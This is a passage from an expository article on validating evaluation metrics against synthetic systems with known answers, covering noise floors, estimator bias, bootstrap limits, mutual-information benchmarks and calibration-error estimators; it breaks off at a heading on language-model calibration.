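# Testing evaluation metrics on synthetic systems with known answers, and reporting their noise floors

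## What a metric estimates and what a noise floor is

An evaluation metric turns a limited amount of data about an AI system into a number. Examples include the share of benchmark questions that a language model answers correctly and a score for how unevenly a classifier performs across groups of people. The number depends on the system, but also on which data the evaluator happened to collect and how the metric processes them. Testing a metric on synthetic systems can separate these influences. The tester builds a dataset, a simulated process or a model in which the property of interest has a known value, runs the metric on it many times, and compares the readings with that value. A noise floor describes a metric's readings when the property is absent, or how much its readings vary when the system has not changed. Without a noise floor, a reader can hardly tell whether a reported difference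 of four points is large.

### Two identical models

Suppose two copies of the same language model would each answer 70% of all questions of a certain kind correctly. An evaluator who does not know they are copies tests each on a separate random sample of 200 questions and compares the scores. The standard error of the gap, which is its standard deviation over many repetitions of the test, is √(2 × 0.7 × 0.3 / 200) = 0.046, or 4.6 percentage points. The gap has a roughly bell-shaped distribution centred on zero, so its average size is about 0.80 times the standard error, or 3.7 points. The evaluator will see a gap of five points or more about three times in ten.

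The *estimand* is the quantity the evaluator wants to know, here the difference between the shares of all such questions that the models would get right. Its true value, the *ground truth*, is zero in this example, and we know this only because the example stipulates that the models are copies. The *estimator* is the procedure that turns the 400 marked answers into a reported number. Morris, White and Crowther (2019) use the terms in this sense in *Using simulation studies to evaluate statistical methods*. They reviewed 100 articles with simulation studies from one volume of a medical statistics journal and found that 13 of the 64 studies that targeted an estimand never stated what it was.

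The sampling error of a benchmark score depends on what the evaluator wants to estimate. If the evaluator wants a model's accuracy on exactly these 200 questions, and the model always gives the same answers, the score has no sampling error. If the evaluator wants its accuracy on the whole population of questions they were drawn from, the same score has a standard error of 3.2 points. NIST, the US standards institute, warned in February 2026 that some ways of computing benchmark metrics produce invalid uncertainty estimates or rest on unrecognized assumptions.

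*Bias* is the difference between an estimator's average value over many repetitions and the ground truth, and *variance* is the average squared distance of its values from their own average. If the evaluator keeps the sign of the gap between the copies, positive and negative readings average out to zero, so this estimator has variance but no bias. If the evaluator reports only the size of the gap, the same data give an average of 3.7 points, because no reading can fall below zero. The ground truth is zero, so all of that average is bias. Testing each copy on 800 questions would halve the bias to 1.8 points.

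Kay (2022) explains in *The risk of bias in denoising methods* that the mean squared error (the average squared distance of the readings from the truth) equals the squared bias plus the variance. In his illustration, the true value is 2. Readings centred on 4 with a variance of 0.3 have an expected squared error of 4.3, while readings centred on 2 with a variance of 8 have an expected squared error of 8. The biased procedure has the smaller total error and its readings agree closely with one another, but repeating it only produces more values near 4.

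### The null floor and the repeat floor

A metric's *null floor* is the average and spread of its readings on a system that lacks the property being measured. An evaluator needs it to judge whether a system has the property. The *repeat floor* is the spread of the metric's readings when someone measures an unchanged system repeatedly, and it is needed to judge whether a system has changed.

Suppose the 200 questions are multiple choice with four options. A model that guesses will score 25% on average, with a standard deviation of 3.1 points, and this is the null floor. If the 70% model is tested repeatedly on fresh sets of 200 questions, its scores will average 70%, with a standard deviation of 3.2 points, and this is the repeat floor. A score of 70% is so far above the guessing average that chance is not a plausible explanation. But the test cannot reliably distinguish a 70% model from a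 73% one, because two scores from the same model typically differ by more than 3 points.

Conversely, a metric can give exactly the same result every time it is run on the same data, yet be well above zero when the true value is zero. Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, studied metrics that summarise in one number how much a classifier's performance varies between groups. In one simulation they created 100 groups of 50 people and a classifier that was exactly 80% accurate in every group, so the true variance between groups was zero. But each group's measured accuracy has sampling error with a variance of 0.8 × 0.2 / 50 = 0.0032, and the ordinary variance across groups includes this error. The metric is therefore 0.0032 on average, which corresponds to a standard deviation of 5.7 percentage points between groups that do not differ.

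Lum and colleagues found an upward bias in all six summary metrics they examined. When they divided a fixed number of people into equal-sized groups, the bias grew with the number of groups. A classifier that is equally fair by age and by language would then appear less fair by language if the data contain more languages than age bands. The bias can therefore mislead even a reader who uses the scores only for comparison.

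Calibration error has the same problem. *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* (Roelofs, Cain and colleagues, 2022) showed that a simulated model with perfect calibration still scores well above zero on the standard metric. Even a measure of bias can have a null floor. Kay's measure takes absolute deviations from the truth, in units of standard error, and is about 0.70 for unbiased measurements. He found this value by simulation and plotted it as a baseline beside his results.

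### Why resampling does not find the bias

The bootstrap is a common way to estimate a metric's uncertainty. The analyst draws a new sample of the same size from the data, with replacement, so that some items appear more than once and others drop out. The analyst then recomputes the metric and repeats the process, perhaps 10,000 times. The spread of the results estimates how much the metric would vary across fresh samples. However, *What Teachers Should Know about the Bootstrap* (Hesterberg, 2014) stresses that the results centre on the observed value, not the true one, and drawing more resamples does not change this.

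The bootstrap estimates bias as the average of the resampled values minus the observed value, and this estimate is sometimes informative. In a regression with 100 observations and five predictors, Hesterberg observed an R² (the share of variation that the regression explains) of 0.566 and a bootstrap average of 0.585, which correctly indicates an upward bias. But the calculation uses the observed value in place of the ground truth, and the bias can be quite different at those two values.

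The bootstrap estimate of bias can be far off, as in the example of the identical models. Suppose the copies score 73% and 69%, and the evaluator bootstraps the size of the gap. The resampled gaps scatter around four points, so relatively few fall below zero and change sign when the evaluator takes absolute values. The absolute values average about 4.9 points, which gives a bootstrap bias estimate of 0.9 points, but the estimator's actual bias for two copies is 3.7 points. An evaluator who subtracted the bootstrap estimate would still report a gap of about three points between two copies of the same model.

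Confidence intervals have the same problem. In the simulation with 100 equally accurate groups, Lum and colleagues computed 95% bootstrap intervals for the variance between groups in 1,000 simulated datasets, and the intervals contained the true value 0% of the time. They then tried an estimator that subtracts the expected sampling error and is almost free of bias on the original data, but its intervals also contained the true value 0% of the time. Resampling adds sampling noise to the noise already in the data, and the correction removes only one of the two. When they subtracted both, the intervals contained the true value 99.7% of the time.

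*Performance uncertainty in medical image analysis* (2026) describes the "basic" bootstrap interval, which is designed with bias in mind. It reflects the resampled values around the observed value, assuming that they deviate from the observed value in the same way as the observed value deviates from the truth. That assumption fails for the absolute gap between two copies, for the reason just given.

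Resampling cannot reveal some biases. Hesterberg fits a straight line to points that follow a curve, and the bootstrap lines cluster around the original line even though it is the wrong shape. Similarly, if a faulty grading script rejects one correct answer in twenty, the 70% model will score 66.5% on average. The resamples are drawn from the same wrongly marked answers, so the bootstrap will put an interval around the wrong number. Roelofs and colleagues therefore used resampling to measure variance and simulated data to measure bias, because in simulation they could calculate the true calibration error and subtract it from the metric's average value.

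### Calibration and validity

"Calibration" means different things for models and metrics. A model's *confidence* is well calibrated when, for example, 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are correct. Calibrating a *metric* means running it where the truth is known and recording how its readings relate to that truth, much as a laboratory checks a balance against reference weights. Calibration error measures how well a model's confidence is calibrated, and like any other metric, it needs to be calibrated against known answers.

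Noise and bias both make a reading differ from the estimand. A metric is invalid when the estimand is the wrong quantity for the purpose. For example, if benchmark questions leaked into a model's training data, its score can be a precise and unbiased estimate of its accuracy on those questions but a poor guide to its ability on new ones. Using a larger sample of leaked questions would reduce the noise without making the metric valid.

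A difference in estimand can be mistaken for bias. Morris and colleagues give the example of a randomised trial with a yes-or-no outcome, which one analyst studies with a logistic regression and another with the same regression adjusted for a patient characteristic. On simulated data the two analyses give different average answers because they target different quantities, whose true values differ. In presenting their own correction, Lum and colleagues similarly caution that small measured disparities do not guarantee that a system is fair, and that no statistical adjustment can establish whether the analyst chose the appropriate groups.

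### Where the practice comes from

Analytical chemists have long measured a null floor using a *blank*, a sample that contains none of the substance they are looking for and goes through the same procedure as the rest. Since at least 1962, radiochemists have used hypothesis tests to decide whether a substance is present, according to a radiochemistry manual from the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA, 2015). Lloyd Currie's *Limits for Qualitative Detection and Quantitative Determination* (1968) settled the vocabulary. Currie applied eight published definitions of "detection limit" to one measurement, a ten-minute count of a radioactive source against a background of 20 counts per minute. The resulting limits spanned a factor of nearly 1,000, according to NIST's later appreciation of the paper, which has the same title. He replaced them with definitions based on the scatter of the blank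 and on the rates of false alarms and misses that the chemist will accept.

Statisticians use simulation to study the bias of a method, because they set the true answer themselves. Morris and colleagues found that 75% of the research articles published in *Statistics in Medicine* in 2015 included at least one simulation study. Psychologists who fit mathematical models to people's choices call their version *parameter recovery*. *Ten simple rules for the computational modeling of behavioral data* (Wilson and Collins, 2019) describes the steps, which are to simulate behaviour with known parameter values, fit the model to the simulated data, and compare the fitted values with the true ones. Wilson and Collins describe success as a best case, since real minds are probably more complex than any model that generated the data. The check can also help to find the source of errors. *Assessing the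 validity and reliability of computational phenotyping of motivation*, a study of behavioural tasks that measure motivation, repeated its recovery test on data without noise. Estimates of how much people value things on average improved, which suggested that noise had caused the earlier errors. Estimates of how much those values vary between items remained mediocre, which the study attributed to the model having more parameters than the data could determine.

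Testing a program against a single known answer is not enough. A correct program can miss the truth in one simulated dataset because the data are extreme by chance, and a faulty one can appear to succeed because its error bars are far too wide. Talts, Betancourt and colleagues (2018), in *Validating Bayesian Inference Algorithms with Simulation-Based Calibration*, made this argument about software for Bayesian inference, which combines prior assumptions with data to produce a range of plausible parameter values. Building on work by Geweke (2004) and by Cook, Gelman and Rubin (2006), they draw many true values from the prior, simulate a dataset from each, and record where the true value ranks among the program's draws. If the program is correct, every rank is equally likely. A histogram of the ranks that piles up at both ends means that the program's ranges are too narrow, and a lopsided one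 means bias. Later authors call the method simulation-based calibration *checking* because, as *Simulation-Based Calibration Checking for Bayesian Computation* (2022) explains, it measures departures from calibration and does not produce calibration. Säilynoja, Schmitt and colleagues (2025), in *Posterior SBC*, adapted it to test whether the software works for the particular dataset a researcher has observed.

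Machine-learning researchers now combine these traditions. In *AllotNet*, Nowak (2026) cites both Talts and colleagues and Wilson and Collins in support of a test on a model of how people would share out scarce humanitarian aid. Because real preferences come with "no answer key", he gave a synthetic population known preferences, generated 104 million responses from it, and checked whether the model recovered those preferences. The model passed all sixteen checks fixed in advance, though he concedes that two are weaker than their titles suggest. It has not yet been trained on real people's answers, and the real study will supply several orders of magnitude fewer responses than the synthetic population did.

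## Building a synthetic system whose true answer is known

To measure a metric's bias, a tester needs a system whose true value is known independently of the metric. Sometimes a formula gives this value. Formulas are the most exact source, but the data they apply to is usually the least realistic. Without a formula, the tester can simulate the system at much higher precision than the metric will have in use, distort a solved case in a way that leaves its value unchanged, or pair up real data by a rule of known strength. If none of these is possible, the tester can degrade good outputs in steps and check that the scores fall. Interpretability researchers build synthetic dictionaries of features, and alignment researchers plant behaviours in models, so that they too have known answers to test against.

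Researchers have tried most of these methods on *mutual information*, a measure of how much one variable reveals about another. It can express, for example, how much a neural network's internal representation of an image reveals about the image's class. If p(x, y) is the joint probability density of X and Y, and p(x) and p(y) are their separate densities, then

I(X; Y) = average of ln [ p(x, y) / (p(x) p(y)) ]

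over pairs drawn from the joint distribution. For independent variables the joint density equals the product of the separate ones, so the logarithm is zero everywhere and so is the mutual information. Any dependence, linear or not, makes it positive. Natural logarithms give a value in *nats* and base-2 logarithms give *bits*; 1 nat is 1.44 bits. In practice an evaluator has a limited number of paired observations and no densities, so an estimator has to infer the ratio from the data.

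### Formulas and brute force

For two Gaussian (bell-shaped) variables with correlation r, the mutual information is −0.5 ln(1 − r²) nats, so a correlation of 0.8 gives 0.51 nats. The tester can also choose the mutual information first and solve for the correlation, which is 0.991 for 2 nats. Mutual information adds across independent pairs, so ten pairs, each with a correlation of 0.65, have a total of about 2.7 nats (4 bits).

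Gaussian data are too easy a test for estimators of mutual information, because the mutual information of such data depends only on correlations. An estimator that measures correlations and applies the Gaussian formula will do well even if it handles everything else badly. In *Beyond Normal*, Czyż, Grabowski and colleagues (2023) compared nine estimators, including one of this kind. It was the most effective of the nine on Gaussian data but failed on several other kinds. They concluded that the usual Gaussian tests make estimators look better than they are.

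Some less convenient distributions also have formulas for mutual information, and *Towards Diverse and Comprehensive Benchmarks for Mutual Information Estimation* (Foresti, Franzese and colleagues, 2026) collects a number of them. If X is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and Y records which of n equal bins it fell into, the mutual information is ln n. The paper also includes the correlated Student's t distribution, which is made by dividing correlated Gaussian variables by a shared random factor. The shared factor makes extreme values more common and creates some dependence by itself, so the mutual information is positive even when the Gaussian variables are uncorrelated. A tester who treated the zero-correlation case as a null system would wrongly conclude that an accurate estimator was biased.

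At high values, the Gaussian formula is very sensitive to small changes in correlation. A correlation of 0.999999 corresponds to 6.56 nats and one of 0.999998 to 6.21, so rounding errors in the data can noticeably shift the answer. Foresti and colleagues suggest this is one reason estimates level off at high values, even for Gaussian variables.

When the true answer has no formula, the tester may be able to estimate it precisely from a very large simulated sample. For example, the mutual information of a mixture of two overlapping Gaussians with different correlations has no simple expression, but the tester wrote the simulation and can calculate the density at any point. The tester can compute the logarithm in the definition of mutual information exactly for each simulated pair and average it over a million pairs. For a single Gaussian pair with a correlation of 0.8, that logarithm has a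 standard deviation of 0.8 nats, so the average has a standard error of 0.0008 nats. The estimator under test might receive 1,000 pairs and no densities. The same approach works for benchmark scores if a program can generate fresh questions. A model's accuracy on a million questions is precise to about 0.05 percentage points, so it can serve as the true value when testing a 200-question benchmark with a standard error of 3.2 points.

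Brute-force simulation is slow, because each further digit of precision takes a hundred times as much simulation. It can also miss rare events that matter. If nearly all the information comes from pairs that occur once in a thousand, a run of 1,000 pairs will contain none of them 37% of the time, and the result will be close to zero with a misleadingly small error bar. Running the metric itself on a huge sample helps little, because any error that does not shrink with sample size, such as a grading script rejecting some correct answers, becomes part of the supposed truth.

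### Distorting a solved case

Processing one variable cannot add information about another, a result called the data processing inequality. Exactly reversible processing cannot remove information either, because reversing it would then add some. So an invertible transformation of X or Y alone leaves their mutual information unchanged. Czyż and colleagues prove this for continuous maps that never send two points to the same place, and many of their forty test problems are transformed versions of solved cases. Some maps stretch the tails of a distribution, and others bend a line into a curled-up shape. The hardest rotates each point of a two-dimensional X around the origin by an angle that grows with its squared distance from the origin, so that a straight-line relation with Y becomes a spiral.

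With 10,000 data points, neural estimators, which train a network to tell genuine pairs from mismatched ones, were accurate up to about 5 nats on Gaussian data. After the spiral transformation, they were already inaccurate at 2 nats. The transformation doesn't change the true value, so the loss of accuracy is entirely due to estimator error.

Another of their problems, which needs no transformation, has two pairs of variables with a correlation of 0.8 within each pair, and the remaining variables are pure noise. The true mutual information is therefore 1.02 nats however many noise variables there are. The popular KSG estimator, which uses distances between neighbouring data points, gave about 70% of the true value when X and Y had five dimensions each. With 25 dimensions each it gave 10%, or about 0.1 nats, and a reader would conclude that X and Y were almost unrelated. The neural estimators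 remained stable as the number of dimensions grew.

This method is limited, as Czyż and colleagues acknowledge, because transforming X and Y separately changes the distribution of each variable but not the pattern of dependence between them, which statisticians call the *copula*. A Gaussian dependence stays Gaussian however strange the data look. Foresti and colleagues built their benchmark around this distinction. One family of tests starts from a dependence with a known value, Gaussian or otherwise, and distorts the individual variables. For some of these tests, they trained invertible neural networks, called normalizing flows, to bend Gaussian data into crescents, circles and S-shaped curves. All the estimators did considerably worse on the bent data than on the Gaussian originals.

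Separating the two sources of difficulty also helps find the cause of an error. One variant of MINDE, an estimator that trains a diffusion model on the data, recovered about 100 of 128 nats on 64-dimensional Gaussian data. It recovered about 50 when the variables had the same dependence but were uniformly distributed. The distributions of the individual variables must account for the difference, since nothing else changed.

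But the transformation has to be invertible. In *Accurate Estimation of Mutual Information in High Dimensional Data*, Abdelaleem, Martini and Nemenman (2025) passed ten-dimensional Gaussian variables through neural networks with random, fixed weights. Every estimator then gave too low a value, even with unlimited data, which they attribute to the networks being only partly invertible. If so, the networks lost some of the information, and the nominal value was too high. When the networks expanded the ten variables into 500, the better estimators recovered the nominal value, probably because details lost in one output survived in others.

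They used this expanded system for a harder test with limited data. Ten hidden pairs of variables shared 4 bits in total, and they gave each estimator either 256 or 16,384 pairs of 500-dimensional observations. The table gives some of the results in bits.

| Estimator | 256 pairs | 16,384 pairs |
|---|---|---|
| GAN-DIME | 1.14 | 3.51 |
| LMI | 0.65 | 1.6 |
| MINDE, conditional variant | failed | 130.99 |
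| MINDE, joint variant | failed | 411.87 |
| Abdelaleem and colleagues' protocol | 4.1 | 3.7 |

GAN-DIME, another neural estimator, gave estimates that were 12% too low with ample data and more than 70% too low with little data. Its error bar in the larger sample was only 0.05 bits, so the shortfall could not have been detected from the spread of its estimates. The two MINDE variants were wrong by factors of about 33 and 103.

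Abdelaleem and colleagues' own method performed best, but they had designed the system to have few hidden dimensions, as their method requires. Even so, the method's 0.1-bit error bar for the larger sample excluded the true value. When they spread the same 4 bits over 100 hidden pairs, a standard neural estimator given about 100,000 observations recovered only part of the information, and it did worse with 500 pairs. Gowri, Lun and colleagues (2024) introduced LMI in *Approximating mutual information of high-dimensional variables using learned representations* and found it stable on Gaussian data with up to 5,000 dimensions, provided that few of them carried the dependence. On Abdelaleem and colleagues' system, LMI gave less than half the true value. An estimator's record on its developers' synthetic data is therefore weak evidence of how it will perform elsewhere.

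Foresti and colleagues found "no universal winner" among the estimators they tested. Estimators that use neighbouring points were best in low dimensions. Generative estimators such as MINDE worked better with many dimensions and high values, but tended to overestimate when data were scarce. Two of MINDE's developers co-wrote the benchmark, and its tests also showed that MINDE's joint variant failed badly.

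### Pairing real data

No one knows how to write a formula for the structure of real images and texts, so Gowri and colleagues put the known dependence into labels. They draw pairs of binary labels with a chosen correlation, which makes the mutual information easy to calculate. If each label is 0 or 1 with equal probability and the two agree 90% of the time, their mutual information is 0.53 bits. They then replace each label with a random handwritten example of that digit from MNIST, a standard collection of digit images. In a second dataset, the labels stand for two species, and the researchers replace each one with a protein from that species, represented by 1,024 numbers from a protein language model.

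The pictures share exactly as much information as the labels if every label can be identified with certainty from its picture. Otherwise the true value is below the nominal one, by at most the uncertainty that remains about the two labels once the pictures are known. Gowri and colleagues checked this with a simple classifier, which identified more than 98% of the labels in both datasets. By Fano's inequality, a 2% error rate allows up to 0.14 bits of remaining uncertainty per picture, so this check alone can't rule out a true value 0.28 bits below the nominal one, where the maximum is 1 bit. The real gap is probably much smaller, since a better classifier might make fewer errors, but a tester who wants to detect a bias of 0.1 bits would need to show that.

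On these datasets, KSG ranked the dependences well but underestimated all of them. It underestimated by different amounts for the digits and the proteins, so two datasets with the same true value got different estimates. A researcher who used KSG to compare dependence in images with dependence in proteins could even get wrong which was stronger. Two neural estimators nearly always failed to detect any dependence in the protein data.

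*A Benchmark Suite for Evaluating Neural Mutual Information Estimators on Unstructured Datasets* (Lee and Rhee, 2024) also pairs items of the same class, using both images and texts. It sets the true mutual information with a binary symmetric channel, which flips a bit with a fixed probability. Foresti and colleagues object that pairing by class turns the problem into classification, because an estimator only has to recognise which class an image belongs to. To extend the idea to continuous properties, they draw two correlated brightness levels with a known mutual information and scale a digit image to each. One neural estimator was off by 0.08 nats when the true value was 1 nat and by 2.30 nats when it was 5.

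Pairing by class works less well when the classes overlap. Abdelaleem and colleagues paired noisy images from CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. If the classes were perfectly distinct, the images in each pair would share log₂ 100, or 6.6 bits, but the estimates levelled off at about 4. They attribute the difference to similarity between classes and may well be right, but part of their evidence is that the estimates stopped rising as the sample grew, and a biased estimator can also level off below the truth. The construction gives only an upper limit on the shared information, so we can't tell from an estimate of 4 bits whether the estimator is accurate.

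### Damaging good outputs by degrees

A tester may know which of two translations or summaries should score higher, even though no formula gives their true quality. For mutual information, theory can guarantee such an order, because corrupting an image further cannot increase the information it contains about the original. Foresti and colleagues describe tests that use this fact to catch estimators that get the order wrong, although these tests cannot show whether any single value is right.

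In *LLM as a Meta-Judge*, Eigler, Libovický and Hurych (2026) test metrics that score a generated text by comparing it with a reference. They instruct a language model to rewrite the reference at one of six damage levels. For question answering, level 0 is a faithful paraphrase, level 1 simplifies the wording, and level 2 leaves out a detail such as a name or date. Level 3 replaces a detail with a plausible wrong one, level 4 changes the main subject or object, and level 5 is a fluent answer that is completely false. They then run each metric on the rewritten texts and calculate the rank correlation between its scores and the damage levels. A good metric should give lower scores as the damage increases.

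The authors call these levels *pseudo-labels*. A level records what the model was told to do, and no one has measured how bad the resulting text is. The levels also have no units, so the loss of quality from 1 to 2 may differ from the loss from 4 to 5. Even their order depends on the authors' view that, for example, a missing date is less serious than a wrong one. That view is reasonable for most purposes, but some users might prefer a complete answer with a small error.

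The results also depend on which model damages the texts. For news summaries, one setting of chrF, a metric that counts shared sequences of characters, had a rank correlation with the damage levels of 0.28 when Llama 3.3 70B rewrote the texts from examples. The correlation was 0.73 when Qwen 3 30B rewrote them without examples. Such a large difference for the same metric shows that the damage levels are not ground truth.

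Eigler and colleagues ranked many versions of seven metrics by the method and by human judgement, then correlated the two rankings. The correlation reached 0.956 for questions in Czech with Qwen 3, but for summaries it ranged from 0.04 with Llama 3.3 to 0.83 with Qwen 3. Correlations were high with all three models for translation from Czech to Ukrainian, but partly because one family of metrics discards Cyrillic letters and was so obviously bad that the rest were easier to rank.

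Agreement about rankings is also weak evidence of how good each metric is. On English versions of the Czech questions, a simple form of BLEU, which counts shared words, correlated at 0.51 with human judgements but between −0.15 and 0.13 with the damage levels. This may be because word overlap can favour a false answer over a harmless paraphrase. If the reference is "The bridge opened in 1932", the paraphrase "Traffic first crossed it in 1932" shares few words with it, while the false answer "The bridge opened in 1935" shares almost all of them. Human judges score the outputs of real systems, which may contain fewer pairs like this. Eigler and colleagues accept that a new task may still need some human judgements to check that the method works there.

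Damage done by a fixed program is easier to control, though no one can say how much a given amount should reduce quality. *OmniSynth* (Zhu, Doremus and colleagues, 2026) tested a set of metrics that measure how closely artificial health records resemble real ones. It started with an exact copy of the real table, then added noise, disrupted the relations between columns or deleted entries, with 100 repetitions at each of several sample sizes. The overall scores for resemblance fell as the noise increased, as they should. But a metric designed to compare correlations between columns hardly changed in the scenario that disrupted them. Another scored zero in essentially every scenario with missing entries, because it compared the incomplete tables with complete originals. Both faults would be hard to spot in an average over many metrics.

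### Which systems to include

A set of test systems should contain a null system, several graded levels and a perfect system. Results from Foresti and colleagues show why one or two of these are not enough. They paired photographs by class, compressed each one to 16 numbers, and recorded each estimator's absolute error in nats. WKL, like KSG, uses distances between neighbouring points.

| True value | Error of KSG | Error of WKL | Error of MINDE, joint variant |
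|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 4.06 |
| 0.5 | 0.00 | 0.50 | 4.10 |
| 1.0 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 4.14 |
| 1.5 | 0.00 | 1.50 | 4.85 |
| 2.0 | 0.01 | 2.00 | 6.34 |
| 2.3 | 0.00 | 2.30 | 6.50 |

WKL shows no error on the null system, but at every other level its error equals the true value, as it would if the estimator always returned zero. If the errors of MINDE's joint variant are overestimates, as they were on the 4-bit system, its readings rise in the correct order from about 4 to about 9 nats. It would then pass a test that checked only the ranking, but the null system would reveal the error because the true value there is zero. A null system also reveals a positive null floor, such as that of mutual information computed from a table of counts.

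The graded levels should cover the range the evaluator expects to meet. InfoNCE, a common neural estimator, cannot return more than the logarithm of its batch size (the number of pairs it processes at once), which is 7 bits for batches of 128. Abdelaleem and colleagues found that it was accurate when the true value was 4 bits but stuck near 7 when the true value was 8. A test that stopped at 4 bits would have missed the limit.

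The definition of a perfect system depends on the estimand. With ten equally common classes and labels that always agree, mutual information reaches its maximum of ln 10, or 2.3 nats. Continuous variables without noise can share unlimited information, so the tester has to use a high finite value instead. In Zhu and colleagues' tests, an exact copy of the records is perfect for resemblance but the worst possible case for privacy. For a question-answering benchmark, the tester can submit the answer key as if it were a model's output. A script that wrongly rejects one correct answer in twenty will then give the key 95% instead of 100%, which reveals the fault. If the reference answers are noisy, even a perfect system will score below 100%, and the score it reaches is called the *noise ceiling*.

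The test systems should also match the real application in sample size, dimension and noise. GAN-DIME would have passed a lenient test with 16,384 pairs, but with 256 pairs it estimated 1.14 bits when the true value was 4. Abdelaleem and colleagues point out that many published tests give a neural estimator fresh data at every training step, which removes the risk of overfitting and makes the estimator look better than it would with limited data. For dimension, both the number of measured variables and the number that carry the dependence matter. The second number is usually unknown in real data, so it is safer to build systems with several plausible values.

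Adding realistic noise changes the true value as well as how hard it is to estimate. For the Gaussian pair with a correlation of 0.8, adding independent measurement noise to each variable, with half that variable's standard deviation, lowers the correlation to 0.64 and the mutual information from 0.51 to 0.26 nats. A tester who still used 0.51 as the true value would wrongly conclude that an accurate estimator was missing about half the information.

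## Testing whether the metric recovers the known answer

A *recovery test* compares a metric's readings with known true values. *Expected calibration error* (ECE) makes a good example, because simple arithmetic predicts much of what the test will find. To compute it, an evaluator sorts a model's answers into bins by stated confidence, takes the absolute gap between average confidence and the share of correct answers in each bin, and averages the gaps:

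ECE = sum over bins of (n_b / n) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

where n_b is the number of answers in bin b and n is the total. If half the answers have a confidence of 0.8 but only 70% of them are correct, and the other half show no gap, the ECE is 0.05.

### The procedure

1. Fix the truth. Suppose a simulated model states a confidence of 0.55, 0.65, 0.75, 0.85 or 0.95, each equally often, and is right exactly that often. Its true calibration error is zero.
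2. Draw m separate datasets of the size used in practice, say 1,000 answers each.
3. Run the metric on every dataset with the same code and settings as in real use, including its confidence interval if it has one.
4. Compute the bias of the readings, their standard deviation (the spread) and the share of intervals that contain the true value (the *coverage*). With several systems, also compute the rank correlation between readings and true values.
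5. Calculate the simulation's own error, which for the bias is the spread divided by √m.
6. Repeat with other sample sizes, settings and true values.

The simulation's own error is easy to confuse with the spread of the readings. In this example the readings have a standard deviation of about 0.008. With 1,000 datasets, their average has a standard error of 0.008/√1000 = 0.00025, so the tester can estimate the bias precisely. But an evaluator with one dataset gets a single reading, which still varies with a standard deviation of 0.008. When coverage c is estimated from m datasets, its standard error is √(c(1 − c)/m). With 100 datasets and coverage near 95%, that is 2.2 percentage points, which is too large to reliably distinguish intervals with 95% coverage from intervals with 92% coverage.

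Varying the sample size helps to show where an error comes from, because bias due to sampling noise shrinks as the data grow. *Soft Mean Expected Calibration Error (SMECE)* (2026) gives an example of bias that does not shrink. The labels are themselves probabilities, and the simulated model predicts them exactly, yet its ECE stays at 0.115 from 500 items to 10,000, while the spread falls to about a fifth of its original size. The bias remains because ECE is the wrong metric for such labels.

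The main obstacle is computing time. *Calibration Assessment for Nested Uncertainty Sets* (2026) describes the usual coverage simulation and notes that it becomes impractical when one evaluation takes minutes or hours. A thousand runs of ten minutes each would take about a week and would cover only one true value and one sample size.

### A floor calculated by hand

A tester can work out the bias in the five-bin example without a computer. If a bin has n_b answers and a true accuracy of p, its measured accuracy has a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)/n_b). Confidence equals p in this example, so the bin's average gap is about 0.80 times this, as it was for the two identical models. The exact factor is √(2/π), which gives

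√(2p(1 − p) / (π n_b)).

With 1,000 answers, each bin has 200, and the average gaps are 0.028, 0.027, 0.024, 0.020 and 0.012. Their mean, 0.022, is the metric's null floor at this setting, because the true error is zero. With 10,000 answers, the true error is still zero and the floor falls to 0.007.

The noise floor can reverse a ranking. Suppose a second model is overconfident by 1.5 percentage points at every confidence level, and someone tests it on 10,000 answers. Its ECE will average about 0.016, so it will usually look better than the perfectly calibrated model tested on 1,000 answers.

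More bins also raise the floor, because each one holds fewer answers. Splitting the same 1,000 answers into 15 equal bins, the number most researchers use, would raise it from 0.022 to 0.039. Some researchers square the gaps before averaging them. In *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration*, Chatterjee and Barber (2026) derive a floor for this version of about K/(6n) with K equal-width bins, if the model is perfectly calibrated and its confidences are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The 1/6 is the average of p(1 − p) for confidences p in that range. If an evaluator adds bins as the sample grows to keep 20 answers in each, K = n/20 and the floor stays at about 1/120. The square root of that is about 0.09, which a reader could easily mistake for serious miscalibration.

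### Estimators with less bias

Roelofs and colleagues ran recovery tests on more realistic systems in 2022. They took the published outputs of ten image classifiers and fitted two curves to each, one for how often the classifier states each confidence and one for how accuracy depends on confidence. Together the two curves determine the true calibration error, and the researchers drew 1,000 new datasets from them for each setting. They measured calibration error as the square root of the average squared gap between confidence and accuracy, so their values are not directly comparable with the floors of 0.022 and 0.007.

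The standard estimate, with 15 equal-width bins, had a noticeable bias. In a further simulation that varied the true error, the bias was largest for perfectly calibrated models and generally shrank as the true error grew. This is expected because when a bin's true gap is much larger than its sampling error, noise is as likely to reduce the measured gap as to increase it. The bias also depended on the distribution of confidences. With 200 answers, a measured error of 12% could correspond to a true error of 5% or 8%, so no single correction would fit every model.

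The bias also affected decisions. Developers often adjust a trained model's confidences with a *recalibration method*, and use ECE to choose which one. With three candidate methods, using the standard estimate led to the same choice as using the researchers' best estimate of the truth for only three of the ten classifiers, about as many as choosing at random would. Using the researchers' alternative estimator led to the same choice for seven. But the two estimators differed in success on just four classifiers, and if neither were better, all four would favour the same one about one time in eight. The best estimate of the truth also came from fitted curves in which accuracy always rises with confidence, an assumption the alternative estimator shares.

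That alternative, the *monotonic sweep*, chooses the number of bins from the data. It starts with two bins of equal size and increases the number as long as accuracy rises from each bin to the next. A more confident answer should be more likely to be right, so a dip suggests that the bins have become too small and noisy. The estimator then uses the last number of bins without a dip.

The older *debiased* estimator keeps the number of bins fixed and subtracts the expected sampling error from each squared gap. If a bin's measured accuracy is a, an unbiased estimate of its sampling variance is a(1 − a)/(n_b − 1). For example, if 79% of the answers are correct in a bin of 200 with a confidence of 0.75, the squared gap is 0.0016 and the correction is 0.0008, which leaves 0.0008. If 76% are correct, the squared gap is 0.0001, which is smaller than the correction, so the result is negative. The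 average for a calibrated model is zero only if these negative values are kept. An evaluator who replaces a negative total with zero brings back some of the bias.

Roelofs and colleagues found that the monotonic sweep had less bias on systems fitted to real classifiers, while the debiased estimator did better on perfectly calibrated ones, where the sweep chose a poor number of bins. A third estimator, which smooths the data instead of binning them, had the least bias under perfect calibration but by far the most on the realistic systems. It would have ranked first in a test on the null system alone. The realistic systems only approximated the real classifiers. For one classifier, the standard estimate was 23.1% on the real outputs and averaged 19.7% on the simulated ones, a difference larger than many of the biases the researchers wanted to measure.

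### Calibration error in language models

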